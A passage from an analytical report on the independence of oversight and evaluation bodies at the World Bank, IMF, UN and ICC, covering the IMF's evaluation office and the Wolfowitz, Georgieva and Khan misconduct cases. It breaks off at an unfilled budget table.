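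The advertisement describes the head of INT as a key member of the Bank's senior management team, who gives its other members "sound, professional counsel" on fraud risks. This advice is about fraud, not politics, so it is more defensible than Folsom's vague second title. But the head may have to investigate people she advises. The President has also delegated some administrative oversight of INT to the managing director who serves as chief administrative officer. The advertisement does not specify which matters this covers. If they include money or hiring, INT again depends partly on a manager below the President, a dependence that Thornburgh's reforms in 2000 were meant to end.

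If the President can renew her term, Thestrup faces the same pressure as in the earlier example of a critical report. If such a report again cut the chance of renewal from 80 per cent to 50, with four years at stake, it would cost her an expected 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 years' pay. Most INT cases concern outside firms and are unlikely to embarrass a President. The pressure would be greatest when a case involved a senior colleague or the government of a major borrower.

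## Can the IMF's evaluators criticise the board that appoints them?

Volcker thought a board of government officials would supervise investigators badly, because its members might become defensive when a finding concerned their own countries. The IMF's IEO reports to such a board. The Fund's Executive Directors appoint the IEO's head and can dismiss that person at any time. The Directors also approve every loan the Fund makes, so evaluators who criticise a lending policy are usually criticising the Board as well as the staff.

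The evaluators do criticise policies that the Board has approved, and outside reviewers have repeatedly judged them independent. The Board has more influence after the evaluators finish a report, when directors decide which recommendations the Fund should follow. The procedure for deciding favours management.

### Choosing a topic

An evaluation of the Fund's largest loans illustrates the process. The Fund limits how much a country can normally borrow. Since 2002, an "exceptional access" policy has set the conditions for lending more. The evaluators studied the policy from its adoption to mid-2023, using 38 such loans.

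The head of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office chooses its evaluation topics without a Board vote. Under the evaluation policy the office adopted in 2025, it collects suggestions from Executive Directors, governments, Fund staff, campaign groups and the public. It cuts them to a shortlist of about ten, which it discusses with the Directors at a seminar. The head then decides and gives the Board and management reasons for the choice.

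*Managing Risks through Transparent Accountability* (García-Silva, Sembene and Jin, 2024), the report of the fourth outside panel to review the IEO, surveyed Fund staff about who influences the office's choice of topics. More than 80 per cent of respondents thought that management and its strategy department had at least some influence, and about 75 per cent thought the same of the Board. The panel could not check these impressions against documents because the office kept no written record of why it had chosen some topics and rejected others. The IEO has room for only about two evaluations a year, so anyone who could steer it away from an awkward subject might delay criticism for years without any record of it. The 2025 policy sets out criteria for choosing topics, but it still requires the office to give reasons only for the ones it selects.

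Once the head of the office has chosen a topic, the evaluators publish a draft plan and discuss it with the Board at another seminar. They must consult the staff if they want to set a late cut-off date for the period under review, and the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee may have to mediate.

### Access to documents and meetings

Staff must give the IEO the documents and data it requests, except for legally privileged material, personal information about employees and job candidates, and confidential communications within management's "zone of privacy". That zone covers what the Managing Director and her deputies say to people outside the Fund, and communications within and between their offices. If a department and the evaluators disagree, the chair of the Evaluation Committee mediates, and the Board makes the final decision.

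The last exception could matter a great deal when the Fund makes a controversial loan, because the Managing Director's conversations with governments may explain the decision better than any staff paper. The exception has a legitimate purpose, since governments would probably speak less frankly if they expected evaluators to read the record. But the Managing Director chairs the Board that would rule on a dispute about it.

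The evaluators ask staff for interviews directly, without telling management or the Board, and staff must accept. The evaluators can attend Board meetings relevant to their work, except those with restricted attendance. If their presence might make a discussion less candid, the chair of the Evaluation Committee advises on whether to admit them. The Board can therefore keep them out of the meetings where Directors speak most freely.

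### The dispute over Greece, Ireland and Portugal

The most contentious test of these arrangements was the IEO's evaluation of the Fund's part in the crises in Greece, Ireland and Portugal, completed in July 2016. Fund staff disagreed about whether the office should have evaluated programmes that were still running or had recently ended, and some thought this broke the rule against interfering with the Fund's current operations. The Board, the staff and the IEO discussed the objection and agreed the work could go ahead.

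People inside and outside the Fund then disagreed about the findings. *Time for a reboot at a critical time for multilateralism* (Kaberuka, Chia and Meyersson, 2018), the third external review of the office, reports that management sent staff a note reminding them to cooperate fully with the evaluators. It praises management for the note and the Board for its handling of the dispute. The reminder suggests that some staff had not been cooperating fully, and the 2024 panel noted that earlier reviews had found staff reluctant to provide information.

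Management later updated its guidance to confirm that staff must supply information on time and are expected to speak freely. The change seems to have helped, as García-Silva and colleagues heard no complaints about access for 2019 to 2023. But the share of staff who called the IEO's requests "unduly burdensome" rose from 17 to 21 per cent between 2017 and 2023, and the share who called them "excessively intrusive" doubled to 10 per cent, although fewer staff had received a request.

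The rule against the IEO interfering in the Fund's operations has been harder to fix. In 2013 the second outside panel proposed that it should protect only current lending programmes, leaving the IEO free to evaluate everything else. The Board instead added current programmes to the existing wording, so the rule still protects "operational activities", a phrase that could cover almost anything the Fund does. The World Bank's evaluators, by contrast, can assess a programme while it is still running, in time for managers to correct it.

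### Comments, and what a Director's silence means

The evaluators are best protected from interference when their draft report is under review. All the Fund's departments can comment on the draft before it goes to the Board, and the strategy department coordinates their comments. The evaluators do not have to accept any of them, and once the head of the IEO has approved the report, nobody can change it except to correct minor factual errors.

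Management then sends the Board a statement giving the Managing Director's view of each recommendation, and the Board discusses the report. If a Director says nothing about a recommendation in an IEO report, the Board counts the silence as support for the Managing Director's view, whereas silence about a recommendation in a staff paper normally counts as support for the paper.

Suppose that a board has 20 members and management opposes a recommendation. Nine Directors speak for it, three speak against it and eight say nothing. The usual rule counts silence as support, so the recommendation would have the support of 17 Directors, but under the rule for the IEO it has only nine. (The example counts Directors equally, whereas governments' votes at the Fund have different weights.) For the recommendation to pass, enough Directors must speak up against the person chairing the meeting.

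There is a reasonable case for counting a Director's silence as a lack of support. Management has to carry out whatever the Board endorses, and a Director who ignores a recommendation has not shown that she wants the Fund to spend money on it. But the rule also lets Directors side with management without saying why. If a recommendation would embarrass the Board, they can defeat it by not mentioning it.

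On average, well over 80 per cent of Directors and their alternates attend important policy and country discussions. When the Board discussed eight IEO reports between 2013 and 2017, attendance exceeded 80 per cent for only two of them and was as low as 58 per cent for one, according to Kaberuka and colleagues.

The Board's conclusions appear in a document called the Summing Up, so it matters who writes the first draft. Until at least 2018, the strategy department, which also coordinates the staff's comments on IEO reports, usually wrote it. The 2013 panel had wanted the chair of the Evaluation Committee to take this over, but the Board refused. Kaberuka's panel suggested the Secretary's Department, which has no stake in the findings, and that department now writes the draft.

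### What became of the exceptional access report

The Board discussed the exceptional access evaluation in December 2024. The evaluators thought the policy was better than the ad hoc decisions that preceded it, but had fallen short of its aims. Staff had not always applied the tests of a country's debt and market access consistently. Only about a third of the programmes had succeeded, roughly the same share as for ordinary loans, and many borrowers had needed another loan afterwards. Some people suspected that staff had made their assessments favourable to justify loans. The evaluators found no direct evidence of this, but thought perceptions of bias had damaged the policy's credibility.

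These findings concern loans that the Board had approved, and one was about the Board's own role. Special procedures for large loans gave Directors more information but had not consistently led to meaningful engagement. Even so, Directors broadly supported all five recommendations, according to the IEO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). All five are worded as actions for "the Fund", and most of the resulting work falls to staff, so Directors could accept the criticism without promising to change their own conduct.

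The next step was for management to write an implementation plan. These plans cover only the main recommendations, because the Board does not endorse the IEO's more specific suggestions. Management should present a plan to the Evaluation Committee within six months, but both plans that the Board endorsed in 2025 took longer. The plan for exceptional access reached the committee on 22 July 2025, about seven months after the Board's discussion, and the plan for an evaluation of the Fund's expansion into new policy areas took about eight months. After the committee endorses a plan, the Board usually approves it without a meeting.

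The first recommendation on exceptional access was that the Fund should review the policy, which it had not done comprehensively since 2004, and then keep reviewing it regularly. Under the plan, the Fund will do this only after it has completed a different review, on the design of its lending programmes. Several other recommendations will also wait for that review. Staff will improve some guidance in the meantime, and combining related work may well be sensible. But management has agreed to the main recommendation without committing to a date.

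The Fund's internal auditors check progress on all the plans. Their November 2024 report covered 91 actions, of which staff had completed 49 and 42 were still open, 13 of them past their deadline. In an earlier report, which Kaberuka's panel reviewed, 42 of 96 actions were open, and 32 of those needed management or the Board to intervene. The backlog has probably become less serious, but the two reports use different categories, so the comparison is only suggestive. The figures measure whether staff carried out each plan, not whether the plan matched the recommendation.

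Bal Gündüz, an IEO evaluator who worked on the exceptional access report, cautioned that changes at the Fund "may not be solely, or even primarily, motivated by IEO evaluations". The office's influence is therefore hard to measure even when the Fund does what the office recommended.

### When the Board is the subject

The IEO has also evaluated how the Fund is governed, including the Board's role. It completed *Governance of the IMF* in May 2008 and published an update in November 2018. The IEO's *Recurring Issues from a Decade of Evaluation* (2014) included a selection of Directors' views on the Board's own oversight. The Board does not approve the IEO's topics, so no Director could have vetoed the subject of governance. In the 2024 panel's survey of external readers, the 2018 update was the only IEO report since 2017 that more than a third had read or consulted.

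The sharpest recent criticism of the Board came from outside the office. In 2018, Kaberuka's panel concluded that the Board had missed an opportunity to use the IEO to oversee the Fund. The panel found that the Board had paid too little attention to whether management carried out recommendations and had not adequately held anyone to account for slow progress. The auditors and the strategy department attended the Evaluation Committee's discussions of delays, but the staff responsible did not have to explain the delays in person. The Board and the Managing Director were not convinced by the panel's recommendations, according to *Independent evaluations continue to lack traction at IMF* (2018) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that campaigns on the Fund and the Bank.

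The same panel warned against judging the IEO by how many of its recommendations the Board accepts, because this could deter the office from raising issues Directors would rather avoid. It suggested also asking whether the evaluators had brought new ideas and real debate to the Board. If an office's recommendations always win broad support, as those on exceptional access did, the office may be persuasive or may have learned what Directors will accept, and the acceptance rate doesn't show which.

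### Four outside panels

The Board has appointed a panel to review the IEO about every six years. This section relies on García-Silva and colleagues' summary of the first two reviews.

| Panel | On independence | On follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2006, chaired by Karin Lissakers | Vital to the office's credibility, but employment rules and possible conflicts of interest put it at risk | The Fund needed a systematic way to track recommendations |
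| 2013, chaired by José Antonio Ocampo | Worth preserving; the office had performed its mandate well | The Board showed too little ownership, and management had potential conflicts of interest |
| 2018, chaired by Donald Kaberuka | Firm, both in substance and in perception | Too little impact, and too many actions open for too long |
| 2024, chaired by Pablo García-Silva | Strong reputation, though fewer staff rated it highly | Better than before, but still bureaucratic and short of ownership |

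The Fund responded to these complaints mostly with new procedures. After the first review, it introduced implementation plans and regular progress reports. After the second, it moved the progress reports from the strategy department to the internal auditors. The later panels found the follow-up process too bureaucratic. Kaberuka's panel blamed no single party for the IEO's limited impact and called for new commitment from the Board, management and the IEO.

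The 2024 panel's finding on independence is more reassuring, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. About 60 per cent of the staff who answered its survey called the IEO independent or very independent, down roughly 20 percentage points from 2017. The panel writes in the main text that staff perceptions have "not markedly changed" and reports the fall only in a footnote. Only 158 people answered, and response rates had dropped from 26 per cent in 2017 to between 10 and 15 per cent. The fall is larger than chance would normally produce in a sample of that size, but the people who replied may have differed from those who did in 2017.

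The panels are close to the Board. The IMF's *The Terms of Reference for the Panel* (2023) lists the careers of the latest panel's three members. All had been Executive Directors and had sat on the Evaluation Committee, and Daouda Sembene had also worked at the IEO. Zhongxia Jin had chaired the committee and served on the Board until May 2022, so the period he reviewed included more than three years of his own time as a Director. He resigned from the panel in April 2024 to work at another bank, after most of the panel's work was complete. Cyrus Rustomjee, a member of the 2013 panel, later became an assistant director of the IEO.

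Former Directors know how the Board works and can get busy officials to talk to them. Kaberuka's panel criticised the Board harshly even though, according to the Bretton Woods Project, it consisted entirely of former Directors, alternates or governors of the Fund. But the favourable verdicts on the IEO's independence would have been more convincing from a panel without such ties.

### Whom should the evaluators serve first?

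The 2024 panel caused an argument about what the IEO is for. It called support for the Board's oversight "primus inter pares" (first among equals) among the office's three aims, ahead of learning and credibility, because no other body could regularly give the Board independent advice. It argued that learning depends mostly on staff and management, and that credibility would follow from good oversight.

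Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva disagreed. In her *Statement by the Managing Director on the External Evaluation* (2024), she called the aims equally important and wanted the IEO to maintain a "strict arms-length relationship with the Board". She argued that because the Board approves all the Fund's lending, outsiders might doubt that the evaluators would criticise its decisions if they mainly served the Board.

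Georgieva had an interest in the outcome, because a Board with better independent advice could supervise her more closely. She also objected to proposals for an interim report on each evaluation's findings and for IEO statements when the Board discussed related policy papers, both of which would have brought the evaluators closer to the Board. But her argument is hard to dismiss as self-serving, because the IEO (2024) agreed with her about the aims. It said that putting oversight first could disturb its distance from the Board, and it too opposed a formal interim report.

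The panel claimed that its surveys supported its ranking, but they only partly did. Among staff, 87 per cent thought transparency and external credibility should be a top priority for the IEO, compared with 81 per cent for oversight and 46 per cent for learning.

In July 2024 the Directors sided with Georgieva and the IEO. They "generally considered these objectives to be equally important", according to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), and many saw no merit in the interim report. The Directors supported letting the IEO speak at Board meetings about implementation plans and progress reports. The staff's paper on carrying out these decisions, the IMF's *Implementing Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the 2024 External Evaluation* (2024), was slightly narrower. It let the office speak about implementation plans in the Evaluation Committee and gave it the option of speaking to the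 full Board about progress reports. Since the Board usually approves the plans without meeting, the difference may be small in practice.

The arm's-length argument is strongest while an evaluation is under way. Directors who saw early findings about their own decisions could press for changes, and evaluators might soften a draft they expected to defend twice. The argument is much weaker once the report is public, because telling Directors whether a new policy does what they asked for would not compromise the evaluators' independence. Georgieva also objected that the discussion would be hard to keep to the IEO's recommendations, but a chair could probably manage that.

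### The reports of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 policy adopted many of the panel's suggestions. It allows the IEO to evaluate a policy while the Fund is still carrying it out. Most Directors had supported this change and a few had opposed it. Georgieva had warned that such evaluations could come too early to draw useful lessons, and that ongoing loans should remain off limits. The office was already trying the approach with an evaluation of the Fund's work on climate change since 2021, which was due in mid-2026. An evaluation of how the Fund deals with the debts of low-income countries was due in the second half of the year.

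In December 2025 the IEO released its evaluation of the Fund's advice on taxes and public spending. Its recommendations included that the Fund explain more clearly the trade-offs between long-term spending needs and sustainable public finances. Bretton Woods Project's *IEO fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) reported that the evaluation confirmed many findings from campaign groups' research. Bretton Woods Project has long criticised the Fund, so it had reason to emphasise the points of agreement.

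The fiscal evaluation will feed into a broad review of how the Fund monitors its members' economies, which the Fund plans to complete in 2026. Management has also left part of its response to the evaluation of new policy areas until that review. Whether staff have acted on the IEO's advice will therefore depend largely on a paper that staff write. The evaluators can consult staff informally during drafting and take unresolved disagreements to the Evaluation Committee. If the committee does not take up the evaluators' concerns, Directors may approve the new policy without hearing that it falls short of what they endorsed.

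## Who investigates when the accused is the head of the organization?

The IEO can tell the IMF's Board that a lending policy failed, but it has no power to investigate whether the Managing Director broke a rule. OIOS and INT investigate people, but both report to the executive head. If OIOS accused the Secretary-General of misconduct, it would send its findings to him, and he decides whom to discipline. At the World Bank, the President appoints the head of INT, who would have to investigate any accusation against the President.

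When investigators report to the person they are investigating, witnesses who still work for the accused may say less than they know, and many outsiders will doubt a finding that nothing was wrong. Governments have therefore turned to other investigators. In 2007 the World Bank's Board used a group of its own members, and in 2021 a law firm reported on former leaders of the Bank. The clearest test of this approach began in late 2024, when the member states of the International Criminal Court (ICC) asked OIOS to investigate the court's Prosecutor.

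### Wolfowitz and his partner's pay, 2007

Shaha Riza already worked at the World Bank when her partner, Paul Wolfowitz, became its President in June 2005. The Bank's rules did not let him supervise her. He disclosed the relationship, and the Board's ethics committee, made up of Executive Directors, advised moving her to a job outside his authority and compensating her for the disruption to her career. That August Wolfowitz told the Bank's head of human resources what terms to offer. Riza moved to the US State Department but stayed on the Bank's payroll, with a promotion, a rise of about $47,000 that brought her salary to $180,000 a year, and further rises of 8 per cent annually.

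In early 2006 the ethics committee received an anonymous complaint about the arrangement and decided that it contained nothing new that called for a review. The matter resurfaced in spring 2007, when the press reported Riza's salary and the Bank's staff association called on Wolfowitz to resign. The Board then gave the case to a group of seven Executive Directors. INT was an implausible alternative because its head was Wolfowitz's appointee and Counselor, and the Volcker Panel was already reviewing the unit.

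The group reported in mid-May that Wolfowitz had broken the Bank's code of conduct, its staff rules and his own contract. He answered that he had acted in good faith on the ethics committee's advice, though he had apologised in April for making a mistake. On 17 May the Board announced that he would leave at the end of June. In its statement, the Board accepted that he had acted ethically and in good faith, and attributed mistakes to "a number of individuals".

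The Board reached this result about five weeks after taking up the case in April. It could move quickly because the main evidence was a memorandum that Wolfowitz had written. But the directors were also judging their own institution's handling of the affair, since a committee of the Board had given the advice he relied on and had dismissed the first complaint. Wolfowitz reasonably said that the committee shared the responsibility.

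Governments' interests shaped the outcome. The United States, which by custom chooses the Bank's President, supported Wolfowitz until late in the affair, while several European governments wanted him to go. The Board's mild statement came out of negotiations over the terms of his departure. The statement helped get him out of office, but it made the group's finding that he had broken the rules less clear.

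### Doing Business and the IMF's Managing Director, 2021

*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Many governments cared strongly about their rank. In 2020, after staff raised concerns about altered data, the Bank paused the report while it investigated. An internal review published that December found irregularities affecting China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. It also raised questions about the conduct of senior people. These went to the Bank's ethics committee, which asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate.

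WilmerHale's findings, which the Bank published on 16 September 2021, covered Kristalina Georgieva, by then Managing Director of the IMF. She had been the Bank's chief executive, its second most senior official, when staff prepared the 2018 edition of Doing Business. According to the lawyers, Georgieva and an adviser put "undue pressure" on staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. China ranked 78th in the published edition, but the earlier data would have put it 85th. The lawyers also described pressure from the office of Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's President.

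Georgieva said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her. Her lawyer complained that WilmerHale had treated her as a witness and never told her she was a subject of the investigation, so she had no proper chance to answer. The firm said it had followed the Bank's rules.

The Bank had investigated, but only the IMF's Board could decide whether Georgieva kept her job. The Board heard from both the law firm and Georgieva. On 11 October, 25 days after the Bank published the report, the Board said the information it had seen "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it reaffirmed its confidence in her. Kim had left the Bank in 2019, so no governing body had to decide whether he kept his job.

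The Board asked whether the evidence was conclusive, which is a demanding test, and did not say that WilmerHale was wrong, so its statement leaves open what happened in 2017. Governments again had opinions about the outcome. European governments, including France, supported Georgieva, while the US Treasury was more sceptical but accepted that there was no basis for removing her without more direct evidence. A Board of government representatives could hardly have ignored these views. But hiring lawyers at least made a detailed account of the evidence public before the directors met, so anyone could compare it with their decision.

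### The court whose own investigators stood aside

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which is separate from the UN, tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its 125 member states meet as the Assembly of States Parties, which elects the Prosecutor, and a 21-member Bureau acts for the Assembly between sessions. In 2021 the members elected Karim Khan, a British barrister, as Prosecutor for a nine-year term.

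The ICC Prosecutor is not an executive head in the UN sense, since the court also has a President and a Registrar, but he runs his own office. The ICC seemed better prepared than the UN or the Bank to investigate someone at his level. Its oversight office, the Independent Oversight Mechanism, answers to member states and operates independently of the court, according to the Assembly of States Parties' *President of the ASP statement on alleged misconduct*. OIOS and INT lack this reporting line.

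In May 2024, two staff members told the Mechanism that Khan had sexually harassed a woman who worked for him. The Mechanism closed the case after five days because she chose not to file a formal complaint. She said she feared retaliation, according to the Associated Press article *Judges say ICC prosecutor in sexual misconduct inquiry can potentially resume work*.

The Mechanism normally seeks an alleged victim's consent before it investigates, which protects people from inquiries they do not want. But fear of retaliation is likely to be greatest when the accused runs the office, so the rule can stop an investigation in the cases where outsiders would most want one. Laucci (2026), a defence counsel at the court, argues that the Mechanism did not need a formal complaint under its mandate and that its decision not to proceed caused the two years of improvisation that followed.

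Laucci suggests that the investigators may have made this decision because they expected Khan to challenge their authority. The court had never written the Mechanism's mandate into its internal rules, and the court's bar association had pointed out the gap in 2018, when Khan was the association's president. Laucci calls this explanation plausible but has no direct evidence for it, and the woman's refusal to complain explains the decision well enough.

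The allegations became public on 24 October 2024. Khan denied them and four days later himself asked the Mechanism to investigate. The Mechanism instead told the Bureau that it would not object to an outside investigator. Päivi Kaukoranta of Finland, President of the Assembly of States Parties, announced on 11 November that she was seeking one. In her published statement, she mentioned "perceptions of possible and future conflicts of interest" but did not explain what the conflicts were.

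The outside investigator was OIOS. Kaukoranta first named it publicly on 18 May 2025, the day Khan went on leave and his two deputies took over, according to the *Q&A on the Disciplinary Proceedings involving the ICC Prosecutor* (2026) by the human rights federation FIDH and five other campaign groups. Khan had run his office for almost seven months after the allegations became public, with potential witnesses working under him. The Associated Press reported that the investigators' report also covered "retaliatory" behaviour towards two staff members who had supported the woman.

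The legal basis for bringing in OIOS was weak. The Mechanism's mandate described it as "the only body authorized" to investigate complaints against elected officials, and the Assembly did not change the rules to allow outside investigators until December 2025, the month OIOS finished its work. Laucci sees this as an attempt to legalise the arrangement retroactively. The Mechanism had, however, agreed to step aside.

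### A report that two bodies read differently

OIOS took thirteen months to deliver its report. In October 2025, *Failing the Institution?*, an article on the international law website Opinio Juris, criticized the lack of a published result after almost a year. The Bureau had expected the report that month, but the Assembly's presidency did not receive it until 11 December.

Members of the Bureau got the full report, and the other member states got a summary. The Bureau published neither. The public knows their contents only through leaks, chiefly to the Associated Press, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. According to the copy the Associated Press saw, OIOS found evidence of "nonconsensual sexual contact" in Khan's office, at his home and on official trips. Khan's lawyers said he denied any such conduct and denied having had a consensual relationship.

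The Bureau had arranged for three judges from outside the court to advise it on what the findings meant in law. They reviewed more than 5,000 pages of evidence and delivered an 85-page opinion on 9 March 2026. Middle East Eye reported that month that most member states had not seen it. The judges unanimously concluded that the findings "do not establish misconduct or breach of duty", but said they could not settle whether the alleged misconduct had happened. The news site therefore overstated the opinion when it reported that they had cleared Khan of all wrongdoing.

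The judges complained that the OIOS investigators had not said which witnesses they believed and had left inconsistencies in the accounts unresolved. But the Bureau had told the judges to stick to the law and not to establish facts, and OIOS's task was to collect evidence, not to decide whether it amounted to misconduct. Each body thus left the central question of whom to believe to someone else. FIDH and its partners found no report that the judges had gone back to OIOS for an answer.

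Part of the trouble was that OIOS investigators normally prepare cases for a different legal system, that of the UN, whose tribunals require "clear and convincing evidence" before upholding a dismissal for misconduct. This means the misconduct must be highly probable. ICC staff cases go to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Real tribunals do not use percentages, but an accusation that investigators thought 85 per cent likely to be true might meet the UN's standard and would probably fail the ILO tribunal's. Laucci argues that the Assembly was wrong to choose an investigator that did not work to the court's standard.

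FIDH and its partners answer that the judges should perhaps not have applied any standard of proof, since their job was only to classify facts. They add that the ILO tribunal itself says the standard must not make discipline impossible, and that it is unclear whether the tribunal's rules cover elected officials. These are good points, but somebody still had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough, and the Assembly had not said beforehand who would do that or what test they would use.

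### Whether the Bureau could overrule the judges

On 1 April 2026 the Bureau voted by 15 to 4, with two abstentions, to continue despite the judges' advice. Karnavas's *THE ICC AT AN INFLECTION POINT* quotes Sareta Ashraph, Khan's lead counsel, as warning that departing from that advice would raise the question of whether the process rested on law or on "politics and power". Khan and the woman then each sent written submissions. On 8 June the Bureau suspended Khan on full pay and referred the case to the Assembly.

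The lawyers disagree about whether the rules allowed this. Laucci reads the December 2025 amendments as letting the Bureau depart from the judges only if they had found some misconduct, and then only on how serious it was. FIDH and its partners point to a rule of the Assembly under which the Bureau may recommend removal even if the judges advise that the facts "establish no misconduct". Laucci acknowledges this rule but thinks it conflicts with the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence, which rank higher.

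FIDH's reading looks more natural, because an adviser whose negative answer binds the Bureau does more than advise. But the Assembly wrote the rules while the case was under way, which gave Khan's lawyers an argument that better drafting would have prevented.

According to FIDH, if the Assembly had voted against removal, the case would have gone back to the Bureau, which would have had to impose a lesser penalty. The Assembly could decide whether Khan lost his job but could not clear him, so the finding of guilt rested largely with the Bureau, a body of 21 governments whose reasons are still confidential.

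### The vote to remove Khan

The Assembly met at UN headquarters in New York on 24 July 2026. In the morning, a motion that would have made it harder to remove Khan failed (Quell, *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor*, 2026). The members then voted 82 to 13, in private and by secret ballot, to dismiss him (Prospect, *Donald Trump versus the ICC*, 2026). He was the first Prosecutor to be removed by such a vote.

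Removal required an absolute majority of all members, 63 of 125, not just of those voting. Before the vote, the Assembly had waived the loss of voting rights for seven states that owed the court money, and two more had recovered theirs by paying, according to the United Nations' *Special session of the Assembly on disciplinary proceedings involving an elected official* (2026), a transcript of the opening. At least 73 other states voted against Khan, so the waivers did not decide the result.

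Khan did not attend the session. His lawyer, Tayab Ali, said that Khan had been shut out and not allowed to make submissions, according to JURIST's *International Criminal Court votes to remove Chief prosecutor following sexual misconduct allegations* (2026). Laucci notes that the sanctions the United States imposed on Khan over the court's investigations would have kept him out of New York in any case. The Bureau had reportedly chosen the city because every member state has a mission there.

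Kaukoranta told the closing meeting that the process had fully respected Khan's rights. She said the material before the member states included his written submissions to the judges and the Bureau, as well as the OIOS report and its evidence. His lawyer's complaint is therefore accurate about the session but overstated about the whole process. Still, an official facing dismissal should probably be able to speak to the people who will vote on it, and a video link would have got round the sanctions with little difficulty.

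### Was it a political vote?

Khan asked judges for arrest warrants against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his defence minister on 20 May 2024, about two weeks after the first report to the Mechanism. The timing led some critics to suspect that he had sought the warrants to distract from the allegations, while his lawyers said he faced an "orchestrated campaign" because of the warrants.

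FIDH and its partners say no public evidence connects the staff who raised the allegations with any plot. They cite press reports that private intelligence firms in London spent months looking for links between the woman and Israel and found none. The firms reportedly also targeted one of the Assembly's vice-presidents, a deputy prosecutor and Kaukoranta. Attempts to influence an inquiry can therefore target the people who run it as well as the witnesses.

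Middle East Eye reported that some Bureau members, mainly Western governments, wanted to set the judges' opinion aside. Even if so, Western members are too few to supply 82 votes. The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands, whose government had much to lose if the warrants failed, also rejected the idea that the vote was a proxy for any case before the court. With a secret ballot, no one can check individual motives, but a powerful government also finds it harder to punish or reward a vote.

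The United States, which has put the most pressure on the court, is not a member and had no vote. It kept up the pressure after Khan left, and on 9 October it imposed sanctions on the whole court but allowed certain transactions for six months. Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026) called this an ultimatum to member states. Ahead of the Assembly's annual session, due to open on 30 November, some member states were reportedly considering whether to exempt heads of state or citizens of non-member countries from prosecution.

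Khan's two deputies took charge of the office until the members could elect a successor. By early September the Assembly had not announced a timetable for the election, and Khan's own election had taken nearly 18 months. He plans to challenge his removal by every available legal route. The ILO tribunal has accepted cases from the court's judges but has never decided whether it can review the removal of a Prosecutor. Abdul Koroma, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, had advised member states that an appeal there would have a considerable chance of success, according to an article reposted by the Lemkin Institute. It is unclear what would happen if the tribunal took the case and overruled the Assembly.

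### Comparing the three routes

| | Wolfowitz | Georgieva | Khan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the complaint | The Board's ethics committee, which closed it in 2006 | World Bank managers, then the ethics committee | The court's Independent Oversight Mechanism, which closed it after five days |
| Who chose the investigator | The Board chose seven of its own members | The Bank's ethics committee chose a law firm | The Assembly's President, after consulting the Bureau, chose OIOS |
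| Who saw the report | The Board, then the public | The Bank's Board, then the IMF's Board and the public | The Bureau in full and other members in summary, with more available before the vote; the public saw only leaks |
| Who decided | The Board, in a negotiated resignation | The IMF's Board, which kept her | The Assembly, which removed him |
| Time | Five weeks after the Board took it up, but more than a year after the first complaint | About nine months from the Bank's internal review to the lawyers' report, then 25 days | Nearly 27 months from first report to removal |
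| The accused's answer | He followed the ethics committee's advice in good faith | She disagreed fundamentally with the findings | He denies all misconduct |

The board group was by far the fastest, partly because a signed memorandum about pay takes less time to assess than conflicting accounts of what happened between two people in private. Any investigator would have needed months for the Khan case. But a little over six of its 27 months passed before Kaukoranta sought an outside investigator, and another seven and a half passed after OIOS had reported. Those delays came from missing rules. Member states could shorten future ones by settling in advance who takes over a case and who reads the report.

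OIOS was the most independent investigator of the three. Khan had no say over its budget, its staff or their careers, and OIOS's own chief, the UN Secretary-General, had no obvious stake in the result. A law firm is independent of the accused but not of its client, which chooses the firm and sets its questions. In Georgieva's case the client was her former employer, whose current leaders may have been glad to blame people who had left. Directors investigating a President they meet every week are the least independent, even when they reach a critical conclusion, as they did in 2007.

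Borrowing another organization's oversight office has drawbacks. OIOS knew the court's law less well than the Mechanism did, and it has its own UN work to do with a staff reduced by budget cuts. The arrangement also depends on the lender's goodwill. The UN was not in dispute with the ICC, but an organization in dispute with others might find none willing to lend investigators, or might not trust those it was offered.

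Governments made the final decision under every route, and it is hard to see how any route could avoid this, because normally only those who appoint an executive head can dismiss one. The routes differed more in how much governments could do before that point. In the Wolfowitz case, directors investigated, judged and bargained over the wording. In the Georgieva case, independent lawyers published the evidence, and the directors had to explain their decision in light of it. In the Khan case, the investigators were the most detached, but because their report was secret, the Bureau could decide what it proved without showing anyone its reasoning. Publishing the full report would have exposed the woman, but a version without identifying details, like those the World Bank promised for INT's reports, might have been a tolerable compromise.

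Laucci wants the court to put an independent disciplinary panel between the investigators and the Assembly. The panel would hear both sides and decide whether misconduct had occurred, and member states would vote only on the penalty. An outside review of the court recommended such a system in 2020. *Removal of Karim Khan*, by the Berlin-based human rights law group ECCHR, also calls for a review of the decision-making structures and of the threshold for establishing facts, though it puts more weight on protecting complainants.

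The difficulty with a binding panel is the standard of proof. If the panel had to be certain beyond reasonable doubt, an executive head could stay in office even though most member states and most of her staff believed the accusation. Governments might then look for another way to remove her. A panel that could question witnesses and applied the UN's test of high probability would be a better compromise, provided that its rules were set before anyone was accused.

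Where a complaint goes first may matter as much as who investigates it. The Bank's ethics committee and the court's Mechanism each closed a case that the press later reopened, and neither body answered to the person accused. A rule sending any serious allegation against the head automatically to an outside investigator, whether or not the alleged victim wants to make a formal complaint, would have taken the decision to close the case away from both bodies. It would also lead to some inquiries that are unfounded or that the alleged victim does not want, so the investigator would need the power to end weak cases early and to protect victims who prefer not to take part.

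## Can an office be weakened through its budget, its secrecy rules or unheeded advice?

Accusations against an executive head are rare, but every year an oversight office needs money, readers for its reports and managers who will act on its advice. It can lose any of these while its own head stays in place, sometimes without anyone intending the damage. The best evidence comes from OIOS, which went through deep cuts in 2025 and 2026 and publishes detailed figures on its recommendations.

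### Who pays the auditors

In June 2025 the UN proposed a 2026 budget of about $75.8 million for OIOS, 4 per cent more than the year before. The Independent Audit Advisory Committee broke the budget down by source.

| Source | Proposed for 2026 | Share | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
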